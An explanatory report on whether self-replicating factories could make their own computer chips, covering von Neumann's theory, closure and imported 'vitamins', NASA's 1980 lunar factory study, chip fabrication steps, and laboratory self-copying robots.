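# Whether self-replicating factories could reproduce semiconductor fabrication

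## What self-replication and chipmaking involve

A self-replicating machine is a machine, or a set of machines, that can build a working copy of itself from materials around it. Mathematicians and engineers have studied such machines since the 1940s. Engineers have mostly considered using them in space, because a small factory that copied itself on the Moon could grow into a large industry without anyone having to launch all its equipment from Earth. Computer chips are the hardest part of these designs, because the machines need electronics to control them, and a plant that makes modern electronics is harder to build than almost anything else a factory might contain.

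This report covers machinery of ordinary size, such as furnaces, machine tools, robots and chip plants. Some of the same writers also work on molecular manufacturing, which would assemble products atom by atom, but that raises different problems. Judging whether a self-replicating factory could make its own chips requires some knowledge of how chips are made and of the theory of self-replication, which was developed first.

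### Von Neumann's machine and its lake of parts

The theory of self-replicating machines goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), he asked whether a machine built from about a dozen kinds of standard parts could assemble exact copies of itself if it were placed in a reservoir where large numbers of the same parts were floating.

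There were reasons to expect that a machine could not build a copy of itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. To build another machine, it seems to need a complete description of that machine and rules for assembling it, so each machine in a series should be simpler than the one that built it. Giving a machine a description of itself seems to make the problem worse, because the description is part of the machine and would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

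Von Neumann solved this problem by separating the use of a description from the copying of it. His machine has three parts. The constructor, A, builds any machine made from the standard parts when given its description. The copier, B, duplicates a description without acting on it. The controller, C, has A build the machine described and B copy the description, then inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it. When given a description of A, B and C together, the machine builds a second A, B and C containing the same description, which can then reproduce in the same way. The description doesn't have to contain itself, because B simply copies it. The argument isn't circular, because A, B and C work for any description, and von Neumann defined them before choosing the one that describes them.

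*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's explanation that a self-replicating machine reads its instructions twice, once as commands and once as data. If the instructions also describe another product, the machine makes that product as well as its copy, as a useful factory would need to do.

This version is called the kinematic machine because its parts move. Its instructions are stored on a tape made of girders, in which a protruding girder stands for 1 and a missing one for 0. Von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which the logician Arthur Burks completed and edited after von Neumann's death, lists eight kinds of part. Four are mechanical: a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, a device that welds two parts together and a device that cuts them apart. The other four handle signals. Three of these are logic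 gates in present-day terms, the elements from which engineers build processors. One passes a signal on if either of two inputs is active, one only if both are, and one only if the first is active and the second is not. The fourth is a source of signals. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, pictured switches and delay elements floating among the girders on an endless lake.

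The kinematic machine collects its electronic parts ready-made from its surroundings. Von Neumann told his audience that in taking the parts as given, one has "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. He also left out energy, which he meant to come back to later, and warned that a careless choice of parts can define the whole problem away. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, give the extreme case of a robot that only has to push a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot in order to "reproduce". A factory that buys its processors and makes the rest of itself does much more than that robot, but the difference is one of degree.

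Von Neumann showed that it is logically possible for a machine to make a copy as complicated as itself, provided that the right parts are available. His rigorous version used a different model, a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules, which is less like metal and silicon than the lake was. Neither model shows whether a machine could make a transistor.

### Closure, or where the parts come from

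Engineers took up the discarded half of the problem as closure, the degree to which a system can make everything it consists of and needs. A factory with full closure still takes in ore and sunlight, but nobody has to send it anything. Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish three types of closure. Matter closure is the ability to work materials in all the ways that building a copy requires, energy closure is the ability to generate enough power in the right form, and information closure is the ability to direct the whole process. A lunar factory that made all its own hardware but relied on controllers on Earth to direct it would have matter closure but not information closure.

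In this literature, the seed is the first set of machines delivered to a site, from which the rest is grown. The NASA team's seed weighed 100 tons, and Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe it expanding on the Moon to an adult size fixed in advance. Vitamins are parts that a replicating system cannot make and must import, as the human body must take in vitamin C. They are typically light and hard to manufacture, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Freitas and Gilbreath, who give these examples, report that earlier studies of space manufacturing put attainable closure at 90 to 96%, leaving 4 to 10% to be supplied as vitamins.

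Those percentages need some care because they came from plants that would make other products, not copies of themselves. The usual measure is also based on mass. It is the mass of what comes from outside divided by the mass of everything needed to make the copy. Chips weigh very little, so a factory could score extremely well and still be unable to make a single processor.

The NASA team's own tests are stricter. They require the system to make every part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A factory that can make every part except one kind of chip fails the first test. A factory with a working chip line fails the second if the line cannot make enough chips for all the new robots and machine tools and for the second chip line. If the factory is meant to copy itself in a year, the chips have to be ready within that year.

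If a factory fails a test, its designers can add a machine to fill the gap. But the factory may be unable to make some of the new machine's parts, and it then needs further machines. Freitas and Gilbreath use a convergence argument to determine whether this process ends. If making each part requires, on average, one or more parts not already in the design, the list of parts grows without end and full closure is impossible. If the average is below one, the list settles at some finite size.

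The arithmetic is that of a geometric series. Call the average m, and let the design start with N kinds of part. Making those takes mN new kinds, making the new kinds takes m²N more, and so on:

N + mN + m²N + m³N + … = N/(1 − m), if m is below 1.

A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part ends up with 2,000 if m is 0.5, 10,000 if m is 0.9, and 100,000 if m is 0.99. In the last case, the hundredth round still adds about 366 new kinds. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real factory, but the final count can depend heavily on a difference in m that no designer could estimate with confidence at the outset.

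An average can also hide which parts require many new kinds. With 1,000 kinds of part and m at 0.5, every second part might require one new kind, or 999 parts might require none and the last, a chip, might require 500. In the second case, importing the chip removes the need to make those 500 kinds as well, which is most of the appeal of vitamins.

In practice m should fall as the design grows, since more of what each new machine needs (motors, shafts, wiring) will already be on the list. Freitas and Gilbreath cite a similar argument by von Tiesenhausen and Darbro. All existing machines together contain a finite number of parts, many of them identical. A finite number of operations produces these parts, and a smaller number of machines performs those operations, because some machines make several kinds of part. Hence a finite set of machines can make every machine. This is correct, but a finite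 set could still be very large, and Freitas and Gilbreath concede that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" is unknown.

At least one system passes. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman, who called the factories of the United States an existence proof: together they make products, and together they must be able to make more factories, since the existing ones had to come from somewhere. One objection is that this system contains people. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system which produces all of its own structure replicates itself whether humans or computers control it, which seems right if the question is about closure of matter. A better objection is that the most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands, so for chips the proof holds for the world's factories but not for one country's.

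Freitas and Merkle's other example is Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, which turned iron ore, coal and rubber into finished cars. They credit it with nearly complete closure in making cars. But to build a second car plant, a car plant would also have to make presses, furnaces and rolling mills, and the list of such equipment is much longer than the list of a car's parts.

### From quartz to a working chip

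How much a chip adds to the list depends on how people make one. The raw material is no obstacle, because silicon is the second most abundant element in the Earth's crust and quartz is silicon combined with oxygen. Producers heat the quartz with carbon to remove the oxygen. They usually do this in a submerged-arc electric furnace, a type also used to make alloys for steel, according to the US Geological Survey's *Silicon Statistics and Information*. The product is 98 to 99% silicon, which is pure enough for aluminium alloys but not for chips.

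Removing the last one or two percent takes a chemical plant. Solid silicon is hard to clean, so producers turn it into a liquid compound. Wacker, a German chemical company, reacts silicon with hydrogen chloride at 300 to 350 °C to form trichlorosilane, which contains silicon, hydrogen and chlorine. Its low boiling point of 31.8 °C makes it fairly easy to purify in tall distillation columns, according to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Production Processes*. The plant then heats the purified vapour to over 1,000 °C and passes it over thin silicon rods, where it breaks down and deposits silicon. This silicon is called polysilicon because it consists of many small crystals.

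Silicon for chips has to be extremely pure. ICIS, a market-data firm, puts electronic-grade silicon at nine to eleven nines, where eleven nines means 99.999999999% pure; solar cells usually need only six to eight. Hemlock Semiconductor's *How Poly is Made* (2022) gives eleven nines for the company's product. That is one part of impurity in 100 billion, about a billion times less than in the 99% pure silicon that leaves the furnace. Sellers do exaggerate purity. Wacker advertises a twelve-nines standard, but Bernreuter Research's *A silicon purity of 12N only exists in the world of marketers* disputes that any silicon is that pure. Even nine nines requires cutting the impurities in furnace silicon about ten-million-fold.

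The carbon, hydrogen and chlorine used in chipmaking are easy to obtain on Earth but scarce on the Moon. Freitas and Gilbreath list their concentrations in the soil of the lunar plains as roughly 104, 55 and 26 parts per million. A factory could recycle much of what it used, but each copy would need its own stock.

The next product is the wafer, the thin disc of very pure silicon on which chips are made. Manufacturers melt the polysilicon in a crucible, dip in a small silicon crystal, and slowly draw it out while turning it. Silicon from the melt freezes onto the crystal and forms a rod up to 30 cm across, which they saw into discs. The crucible must also be very pure so that it doesn't contaminate the melt. The US Geological Survey's *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (2026) defines the grade of natural quartz used in such crucibles as having less than 100 parts per million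 of impurities, and some products contain less than 10. The convergence argument applies here on a small scale, because the factory needs a second pure material, with its own source and treatment, to make the first.

The wafer then goes to a fab, a factory that builds chips on it in layers. Each layer goes through roughly the same cycle, described in *How are microchips made?* by imec, a Belgian nanoelectronics research centre. The cycle starts with deposition, which covers the wafer with a thin film. In one method, gases react on the surface and leave a solid behind. In another, a machine vaporises a metal such as aluminium or titanium in a vacuum and lets it condense on the wafer. The fab therefore needs vacuum chambers and pumps, as well as gases and metals pure enough not to spoil the silicon.

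Lithography comes next, the step that projects or writes a circuit pattern onto the wafer. The fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a material that changes where light strikes it, and shines ultraviolet light through a mask that carries the pattern. The mask is itself difficult to make. Samsung's *A short introduction to semiconductor fabrication* describes manufacturers drawing the pattern on ultra-pure quartz glass with a beam of electrons. Chipmakers use EUV scanners, which use extreme ultraviolet light, for the finest features and older lithography machines for the coarser layers. According to ASML's *How microchips are made*, a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, each aligned with the others to within nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the scanners, assembles them in its own cleanrooms, so a factory that copied a scanner would need one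 cleanroom to build it in and another to use it in.

Etching removes the material that the photoresist leaves exposed. Fabs can do this in a chemical bath, but more often they use plasma, an electrically charged gas. Samsung describes plasma etching as more expensive and complicated, but with a higher yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The depth has to be exact, or the etch damages the layers underneath. ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* mentions memory chips with as many as 175 layers, which make this precision even harder to achieve.

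The next step is doping, in which the manufacturer adds a few chosen foreign atoms to the purified silicon, usually by firing charged atoms at the wafer. These atoms change how well the silicon conducts, and regions of opposite type side by side form a transistor, the tiny switch from which chips are built. Both the amount and the position of the added atoms have to be right. The starting silicon must also be very pure because stray atoms would dope it in the wrong places.

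The cycle then repeats. ASML describes hundreds of steps in all, while imec says the cycle itself repeats hundreds of times. They may be counting differently, but in either case small faults add up. If a chip goes through 500 steps and each step ruins one chip in a hundred, fewer than 1% of the chips survive. If each step ruins one in a thousand, about 61% survive. Real steps are not all equally risky, so this too is only an illustration, but it shows why a fab that performs every step fairly well can still produce almost no working chips.

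Dust is one cause of such faults. The transistors on a current chip measure between 1 and 100 nanometres, so a speck too small to see can cover several of them. ASML reports that most chipmakers work in rooms where a cubic metre of air holds at most ten particles between 100 and 200 nanometres across and none larger. A clean modern hospital has about 10,000 particles in the same volume. To keep the air this clean, chipmakers filter it continuously and control its temperature. Robots carry the wafers between machines, and both the robots and the machines contain chips.

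The last steps in chipmaking are testing and packaging. The manufacturer tests the wafer, cuts it into individual chips, seals each one in a protective case and attaches the pins that connect it to the rest of a device. These steps need less precision than lithography, but a new factory would have to check its first chips with instruments that came in the seed. ASML says the whole process, from design to mass production, can take up to four months, a third of the year that the NASA team allowed for its factory to copy itself.

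### Four answers

Engineers and other writers have proposed four ways for a self-replicating factory to get its electronics. In the first, a single compact factory, grown from a seed, could make its own chips along with everything else. In the second, the factory would make the heavy parts and import its chips as "vitamins". In the third, it would use simpler electronics that it could make with the tools it has. In the fourth and most recent, the factory would no longer be compact, and robots able to do most physical work would copy the whole industrial economy, including chip plants.

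## The 1980 NASA design: one factory that makes its own chips

NASA's summer study worked out the first answer, the single compact factory, in 1980. Freitas and Merkle trace the idea to a workshop that NASA held at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in June 1979. One group there estimated that making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery, would take 6,000 years with ordinary machines but less than 20 with machines that could also copy themselves.

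NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, promoted the idea in a speech that September, and NASA paid for a ten-week study the next summer. The study's leaders informally decided to avoid full self-replication because it was controversial. In the third week, Frosch joined the discussions and insisted that someone look at it, so four participants (Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen) left the team on space materials to work on it. They had about seven weeks left, which may explain why some of their numbers are inconsistent.

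### The 100-ton seed

The four set out their design in NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), a chapter of the study's proceedings. They chose a seed of 100 tons partly because that was very roughly what four Apollo missions could carry to the Moon. A much smaller seed would also have needed a different design, because some equipment can't be scaled down in proportion. For example, the main chemical plant can't practically weigh less than about 1,000 kg, and the seed needed two at 1,250 kg each.

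The seed would unfold on the Moon into a disc 120 metres across. Five paving robots would melt the soil with concentrated sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs, and mining robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the edge. A chemical sector would dissolve the soil in hydrofluoric acid and separate the elements. A fabrication sector would turn these into parts, and an assembly sector would turn the parts into machines. A central computer would direct the work, and a roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts. Robots would add new machines at the rim, so the factory would grow outwards.

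The appendix *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* (LMF stands for Lunar Manufacturing Facility) describes how the factory would make ordinary parts. The team picked four processes that it thought could make most of them: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal from vapour, drawing out fibres, and cutting with lasers. If an average part weighs 100 grams, the seed contains about a million parts, and the casting robot has to make a mould about every 30 seconds for a year. The team thought this was feasible because there might be only about a thousand kinds of part, so the robot could reuse its patterns.

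The team didn't show that the factory could make every part. That would have required a full parts list, and the team estimated that the analysis would take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system. Instead, it checked its four processes against a general list of machine parts, such as bolts, springs, shafts, pipes and gaskets. This is a reasonable argument for a seed built mostly of such parts.

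### How fast the factory would grow

The seed would spend one working year unpacking itself and would then make 100 tons of its own machinery in each working year. If every unit builds one copy a year, the number of units N after T working years follows from

T = 1 + log₂N

and so the number doubles each year after the first. Since each unit makes 100 tons a year, total output is 100N. The printed formula is different. It gives output as 100 log₂N, and Freitas and Zachary, who presented the same factory at a conference in 1981, repeat it. For 512 units this formula yields 900 tons a year, while the study's own growth table lists 51,200. The table is right and the formula is a slip.

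The table also has a second, faster way to grow, in which all the units work together on the next copy. One unit needs a year to build the second, two units need six months to build the third, three need four months to build the fourth, and so on. Some of NASA's figures for both are:

| Working years | Calendar years | Tons a year, each unit building its own copy | Tons a year, all units sharing the work |
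|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1,236,700 |
| 18 | 36 | 13,107,200 | 3,686,551,700 |

A working year takes two calendar years, presumably because the factory runs on sunlight and any place on the Moon is dark half the time. The claims people remember from the study are that output could reach about a million tons a year in 10 years and more than 4 billion tons, roughly the whole industrial output of humanity, in 18. Those are working years, or 20 and 36 calendar years. The claims also depend on the faster way of growing, and the table lists 3.7 billion tons where the text has 4 billion.

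The faster column seems to contain another slip. The team calculated it from the series

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

which makes the second unit appear after a year and a half. But the first unit spends a year unpacking and then needs another year to build the second, so the second can't appear before the end of year two. Correcting this moves the whole column back by about a working year. Output after ten working years is then about 455,000 tons a year instead of 1.2 million. That is still enormous growth, and nothing important about the idea depends on the difference.

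Chipmaking is poorly suited to the faster scheme, however. A hundred units sharing the work would have to finish a copy every three or four working days. But a wafer has to go through its steps in order, and adding a second chip line doesn't make the first wafer finish sooner. The factory would have to start the chips for each copy long before it needed them, when it had fewer chip lines, so it would grow more slowly than the table suggests.

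### Getting the elements out of the soil

The factory can only grow like this if it can extract every element it needs from the soil within the year. Freitas and Zachary measure how hard this is with the extraction ratio, the number of kilograms of soil that the factory has to process for each kilogram of product. For an element n, the ratio is

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Here Oₙ is element n's share of the product's mass, Iₙ is its share of the soil's mass, and Eₙ is the fraction of the element in the soil that the chemical plant recovers. The team set Eₙ at 0.93 for every element. If hydrogen makes up 0.2% of the product and 0.005% of the soil, then Rₙ is 0.002 / (0.93 × 0.00005), or about 43 kg of soil per kilogram of factory.

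If the plant extracts one element after another from the same soil, it only has to dig enough soil for the element that requires the most. The ratio for the whole factory, R, therefore has to equal the largest of the individual ratios. If R is smaller, the factory gets only a fraction R/Rₙ of what it needs of each scarcer element. Adding up the amounts it can get of every element gives its materials closure as a percentage of mass.

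Freitas and Zachary calculated R for three lists of elements. The factory reaches full closure at R = 2,984 with 84 elements in the proportions American industry used in the 1970s. R falls to 1,631 with 28 elements, based on average American consumption of nonfuel minerals, and to 45 with the 18 elements the team chose for its own lunar design. For a 100-ton copy, these ratios mean digging about 298,000, 163,000 and 4,500 tons of soil. This is probably the study's most useful result, because it shows that designers can cut the digging more than sixtyfold by avoiding rare elements.

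All three versions exceed 90% closure at an R of 2 to 14. Closing the remaining gap requires ten to a thousand times as much soil, and the team accepted that importing the last 5 to 10% might be cheaper.

A second appendix, *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, examines each of the 18 elements at a trial value of R = 40. Values above 100 would make it hard to process enough soil in a year, and an earlier design with 84 elements and an R of 26,800 would have needed 500 years to copy itself. At R = 40, hydrogen is in the tightest supply. The 4,000 tons of soil contain about 200 kg of it, and the team assigns 190 kg to water, ammonia, acids and other chemicals, leaving 10 kg for losses.

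That budget assumes the plant recovers all of the hydrogen. At the 93% recovery the team uses elsewhere, it would get 186 kg, which is too little even if nothing leaks. But an eighth more soil would raise R to 45 and cover the shortage, so the materials argument still holds.

That argument proves little about chips, as the example of boron shows. The factory uses boron only to dope silicon. The team expected to extract 4 kg of it, which is 0.004% of the seed's mass and enough for 1,000 to 10,000 kg of chips. A factory that could obtain everything except boron would therefore have a closure of 99.996% but could not make boron-doped chips.

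### A chip process for a vacuum

The parts appendix leaves out chips. For those, the team relied on a separate 1981 paper by Zachary and on another chapter of the proceedings, NASA's *Nonterrestrial Utilization of Materials* (1982). *Nonterrestrial Utilization of Materials* describes an orbiting factory that gets its materials from the Moon, and concludes that most of the usual ways of making chips would not work there. Photoresist consists largely of carbon and hydrogen compounds, which are hard to make from lunar soil and decay quickly in space. The acids and gases that fabs use for etching are also hard to supply in quantity. The design therefore replaces chemical processes with beams wherever possible.

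In the NASA design, a machine first heats a silicon wafer in dry oxygen to grow a protective layer of oxide. A laser might also grow oxide at chosen spots. An ion implanter dopes the wafer with a beam of charged atoms. The NASA team hoped that a computer could eventually steer this beam precisely enough to write the pattern directly into the wafer, several layers deep, without a mask. The impacts knock silicon atoms out of place, so a laser then heats the damaged spots until the crystal regrows.

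The process removes material by bombarding the surface with argon ions through a mask of titanium oxide. This strips away 10 to 300 nanometres a minute, so a layer one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) thick takes about 3 to 100 minutes. The mask also needs a pattern, which a beam presumably has to cut because there is no photoresist. For the wiring, an electron beam vaporises aluminium, which condenses on the chip.

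The other electronic parts would also use materials found on the Moon. Circuit boards would be basalt slabs coated with aluminium, because the usual resins decay in space and copper is rare on the Moon. Capacitors would be made of aluminium and aluminium oxide, and resistors of thin titanium film. The factory would have trouble making light-emitting diodes, which need gallium and arsenic.

There is a good case for this plan. Fabs on Earth need a lot of equipment to make a vacuum, which space already provides. The chip industry was also moving in this direction. Ion implantation was displacing the older method of doping, which uses heat to drive dopant atoms into the silicon. In *Space Semiconductor Processing Factory*, Kudo and Fujisada (1985) reported that Japanese chipmakers were replacing baths of water and acid with dry plasma, and expected them to soon make their most complex chips by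 dry methods alone.

The factory would also use the chips itself, so they could be larger, slower and more expensive than commercial ones, as long as they worked. The standards of the time were also easier to meet than today's. Kudo and Fujisada give the usual feature size in 1985 as 2 micrometres. And since chips weigh so little, even a wasteful process would use only a small share of the factory's materials. If a compact factory of any period could have included a chip plant, one built to the standards of the early 1980s seems like a good candidate.

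### Testing the chip plant

The chip plant's weight is uncertain. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* puts it at 7,000 kg, with a power draw of perhaps 20 kilowatts, and its only source is a personal communication from Meylink. The summary table for the seed lists 3,000 kg, in brackets. The table's totals for the whole seed range from 63,100 to 145,600 kg. The lower total adds up only if the entire fabrication sector weighs 137 kg, so it can't include a chip plant of either weight.

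Adding 7,000 kg to the lower total gives about 70 tons, which is still well under 100, so the discrepancy doesn't rule out the design. But neither number is based on an equipment list. The chapter on the chip process describes the steps but gives no weights for the machines. Later writers have been less optimistic. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) treats heavy chipmaking equipment as the reason to stop short of full closure. A present-day EUV scanner weighs more than the whole seed, although the seed would not have needed chips that advanced.

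The parts of the study are also inconsistent about which process the plant would use. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* includes Freon for etching, nitric acid for making chips and phosphoric acid for photolithography, but NASA's materials chapter rules out conventional photolithography and looks for a substitute for chemical etching. The list of elements, the weight of the plant and the description of the process may therefore belong to three different chip plants. The extra chemicals do no harm, and the appendix mentions that the factory may not need them.

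The study's figures also allow a rough estimate of how fast the factory must make chips. The seed needs 272 billion bits of memory, much of it to store maps and descriptions of its own machines. If it stores all of this on 64-kilobit chips, which were large for 1980, it needs about 4.2 million of them. To give its copy the same memory within a year of continuous operation, the factory has to make about 8 good memory chips a minute, in addition to processors, spares and chips for anything else it produces.

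The rate is about 8,600 memory cells a second. Photolithography can handle this because it exposes a whole chip at once, however many cells it has. A beam has to draw the features one after another and repeat the process for each layer. A plant could run many beams in parallel, but the factory would have to build the same number again for its copy.

Storing some of the data magnetically or using better chips would reduce the number of chips needed. Kudo and Fujisada expected one-megabit memories soon, and with those the factory would need to make only about 260,000 chips, or one every two minutes. A single flash-memory chip can now hold all 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. Better chips make the speed test much easier to pass, but the plant that makes them is much harder to copy.

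Silicon makes up about a fifth of lunar soil, so the factory wouldn't run out of it, but purifying it is a separate problem. The NASA team said it was not clear how lunar silicon would be turned into crystals of the pure element, and simply assumed that it could be. The chemistry appendix suggests zone refining, which might reach 99.9999999% purity, but adds that the team had not investigated this thoroughly.

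In zone refining, a heater moves slowly along a silicon rod and melts a narrow band of it. Most impurities tend to stay in the liquid, so the moving band carries them to the end of the rod. This works badly for boron, which is a serious shortcoming because boron is a dopant. Silicon freezes with about 80% of the melt's boron concentration, so after ten passes even the cleanest part of the rod would still have about a tenth of its original boron.

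Producers on Earth avoid this difficulty by distillation. The NASA factory might have done something similar, since its chemical sector was going to make silane, a gas of silicon and hydrogen. The purity problem therefore looks solvable, but the team didn't design the purification plant or estimate its mass. The plant would have had to purify a lot of silicon, because the solar roof also needed it for about 10,000 square metres of cells.

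It is harder to see how the factory would make its patterning machines. The plaster moulds are accurate to about 0.1 millimetres over small distances, which is 50 times the width of a 2-micrometre feature. Lasers would finish the parts more finely, but an ion implanter or an electron-beam machine also needs a source of charged particles, magnets or electrodes to steer them, stable high-voltage supplies, and a stage that can return a wafer to the same position for every layer. These components are unlike the bolts, springs and pipes on the team's general list of parts.

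The largest gap in the case for the compact factory is that the study doesn't work out how the factory would make a second chip plant, which its copy would need in order to reproduce. One appendix covers the parts of ordinary machines but leaves out electronics, and the chapter on materials covers only how a chip plant would make chips. In terms of the convergence argument, the team never estimated how many new kinds of part a chip plant adds, or how many more kinds those would require.

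The study contains almost no data on yield. The only yield figure in its chapter on materials is about 90%, for resistors made by ion implantation. A resistor is a single component, while a 64-kilobit memory chip has more than 65,000 cells. For half of the chips to work without spare cells, no more than about one cell in 95,000 can fail.

Kudo and Fujisada report that dust was said to cause the largest share of losses in chipmaking. A vacuum helps because there is no air to carry particles. But the chip process came from a study of an orbiting factory, which could draw its vacuum through an opening that faced away from its direction of travel, where there is hardly any stray gas. The replicating factory would sit still on the Moon inside a ring-shaped strip mine, next to furnaces and robots hauling soil. The team could have put the chip line in a sealed building, but the factory would then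 have had more to copy.

The plant may still have been possible, since most of the individual steps existed in laboratories or factories by 1980. But the study supports only the narrower claim that the Moon has the right elements and that there are plausible ways to process them in a vacuum, not that a factory there could make its own chips.

### Chip factories in orbit, and the end of the project

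Other engineers in the 1980s also proposed making chips in space, but in factories that would not copy themselves. Kudo and Fujisada of Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory wanted to put a semiconductor factory in low orbit. They admitted that nobody could say whether growing silicon crystals in space would be profitable, so they proposed turning the crystals into finished chips there, which would be worth far more per kilogram. Robots would do the handling because workers shed dust. The space shuttle would bring all the equipment, gases and raw material from Earth.

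NASA studied something similar while planning its space station. Congress wanted advice by April 1985 on how to use robots and automation there, so NASA set up a study to help provide it. SRI International, a research institute that took part, lists General Electric as the company responsible for space manufacturing. The summary report on that manufacturing work, *Space station automation study*, describes how it narrowed about a hundred candidate missions to two, a plant for growing semiconductor crystals and a plant for making complex chips. Both were attractive test cases because they would need so much automation.

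According to a second abstract of *Space station automation study*, the study found both plants entirely feasible by about 2000 but did not determine whether they would be cost-effective. The likely market was for gallium arsenide, a semiconductor in growing demand. These proposals are some evidence that engineers of the time thought an automated chip line could run in space, but no evidence that such a line could reproduce, because people on Earth would have built all its machines.

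The replicating factory received no funding. Freitas and Merkle attribute this mainly to politics. Frosch left NASA when the presidency changed hands in 1981, and the new leadership decided against funding the idea, probably encouraged by sceptics inside the agency. Von Tiesenhausen applied to NASA for a follow-up study on replication and closure, but apparently nothing came of it. In 1983 Frosch wrote to Freitas that he knew of nobody working seriously on the subject.

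Freitas was one of the factory's four designers, so this is a participant's view. Freitas and Merkle also quote George Friedman, who heard a more technical objection from the heads of two robotics groups, one at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Both heads told him that self-replication was too difficult, would take too long to develop, and wasn't necessary for the missions they had in mind.

Even with funding, the project would not have quickly settled whether the factory could make its own chips. The team proposed to develop the factory in three stages. In the first, a computer with robot arms would assemble another computer and set of arms from large pieces such as finished circuit boards. In the second, it would start from smaller pieces, including individual chips. The robots would begin to build the machines that make the parts only in the third stage, and the team's examples were a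 machine for making gears and one for making circuit boards.

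## Building everything except the chips

The first two stages of the NASA team's plan would have used circuit boards and chips made by others. Some engineers think a replicating system should make everything except its chips, at least for its first few generations.

### Tons of equipment for ounces of chips

Freitas and Merkle quote George Friedman's argument for importing chips. Chipmaking equipment weighs many tons but produces only a few ounces of chips, so copying it to avoid importing them isn't worthwhile. Friedman therefore put microelectronics at the top of everyone's list of vitamins (parts the system imports instead of making), "at least early in the evolution" of the system.

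The physicist Gerard O'Neill, who promoted space settlements, took a similar view in 1990. According to Freitas and Merkle, he thought complete self-replication would not be cost-effective, because many of the complex parts are light and therefore cheap to launch. His lunar factories would copy only their heavy, repetitive parts. He expected less than 50 tons of equipment from Earth to grow, in seven doublings, into an industry that turned about 100,000 tons of lunar material a year into finished structures.

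Freitas and Merkle quantify Friedman's comparison. They divide the machine's weight, several tons, by a chip's weight, several ounces, to get a ratio of about 35,000. If the machine makes one chip a minute, it would take about 2 million seconds, or 24 days, to make its own weight in chips.

The figure of 24 days (35,000 minutes) is correct only if 35,000 chips weigh as much as the machine, which means each chip has to weigh several ounces. That was supposed to be the weight of all the chips in the machine. An ordinary packaged chip weighs about a gram, and at that weight a five-ton machine would need five million minutes, or nine and a half years.

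Neither figure matters much for replication, because a copy of the machine needs only a few ounces of chips. Five ounces is about 140 one-gram chips, which the machine could make in under two and a half hours once its first wafers had gone through all their steps. The larger burden is making the rest of the five tons, such as the vacuum chambers, pumps, power supplies and precision stages, for every new chip machine.

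A more useful ratio compares the mass of the chip plant with the mass of the chips that one copy of the whole factory needs. Suppose a 100-ton factory contains 10 kg of chips and its chip plant weighs 7 tons, the higher of NASA's two figures. Each copy then needs 700 kg of extra equipment for every kilogram of chips it doesn't import. The factory devotes 7% of its output to avoid importing 0.01% of its mass. This ratio is much lower than 35,000, but it still favours importing the chips if shipping is affordable.

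The result depends on how much data each chip can hold. If the NASA factory had stored all its data on 64-kilobit chips weighing a gram each, its memory would have weighed 4.2 tons, about as much as the chip plant. Friedman's argument would therefore have been weak for that factory in 1980, but it is far stronger now that a single chip can hold the same data.

Measuring by weight also leaves out how many new kinds of part a chip plant needs. The computer scientist Nick Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, warns that trying to make the last 1% of a system, its "vitamins", might add more parts that the system can't make than it removes. In the convergence argument, the vitamins could push the average above one. Szabo doesn't claim to know that they do, since there is no good theory of how complex a closed system has to be.

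### Robots that assemble supplied parts

The self-copying machines that engineers have built in laboratories import much more than chips. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes several. In the 1950s Lionel and Roger Penrose designed wooden blocks that interlocked to form copies of an existing pair when someone shook the surface under them. In 2002 Matt Moses built a manipulator from 16 types of snap-together parts. It could assemble a copy of itself from more of these parts, but its structure wasn't stiff enough and it needed outside help to finish.

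In 2003, Suthakorn and colleagues demonstrated a robot that built a copy of itself in 135 seconds. It had little work to do because it started from a few large subsystems and used three assembly stations. In 2005, Zykov and colleagues made stacks of motorised cubes that could pick up more cubes and build another stack. Each cube was already a working machine, and electromagnets held the cubes together.

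*Robotic self-replication* describes a robot that assembled six subsystems into a working replica of itself. Its designers wanted to use many simple parts instead of a few complicated modules, and they measured complexity by counting the active elements in each subsystem and the connections between subsystems. This is a sensible way to measure progress because a robot that assembles simple parts does more of the work of replication than one that joins two finished halves.

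The newest demonstration, *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses complicated modules, each with two motorised joints, magnets at both ends, a battery and a microcontroller (a small computer on a chip). Five modules form a robot called a seal. The parent seal crawled to five spare modules one after another and picked each up with its magnets. The spare modules then folded into a second seal while still attached, and the two robots pulled apart. The parent kept all its original modules, so the copy consisted entirely of supplied ones.

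A person steered the parent robot throughout and judged by eye whether each module had attached. Zhang and colleagues report one successful run for each type of robot, and they haven't yet tested whether a copy can make another copy. Even if a copy can, it will need a new microcontroller for every module.

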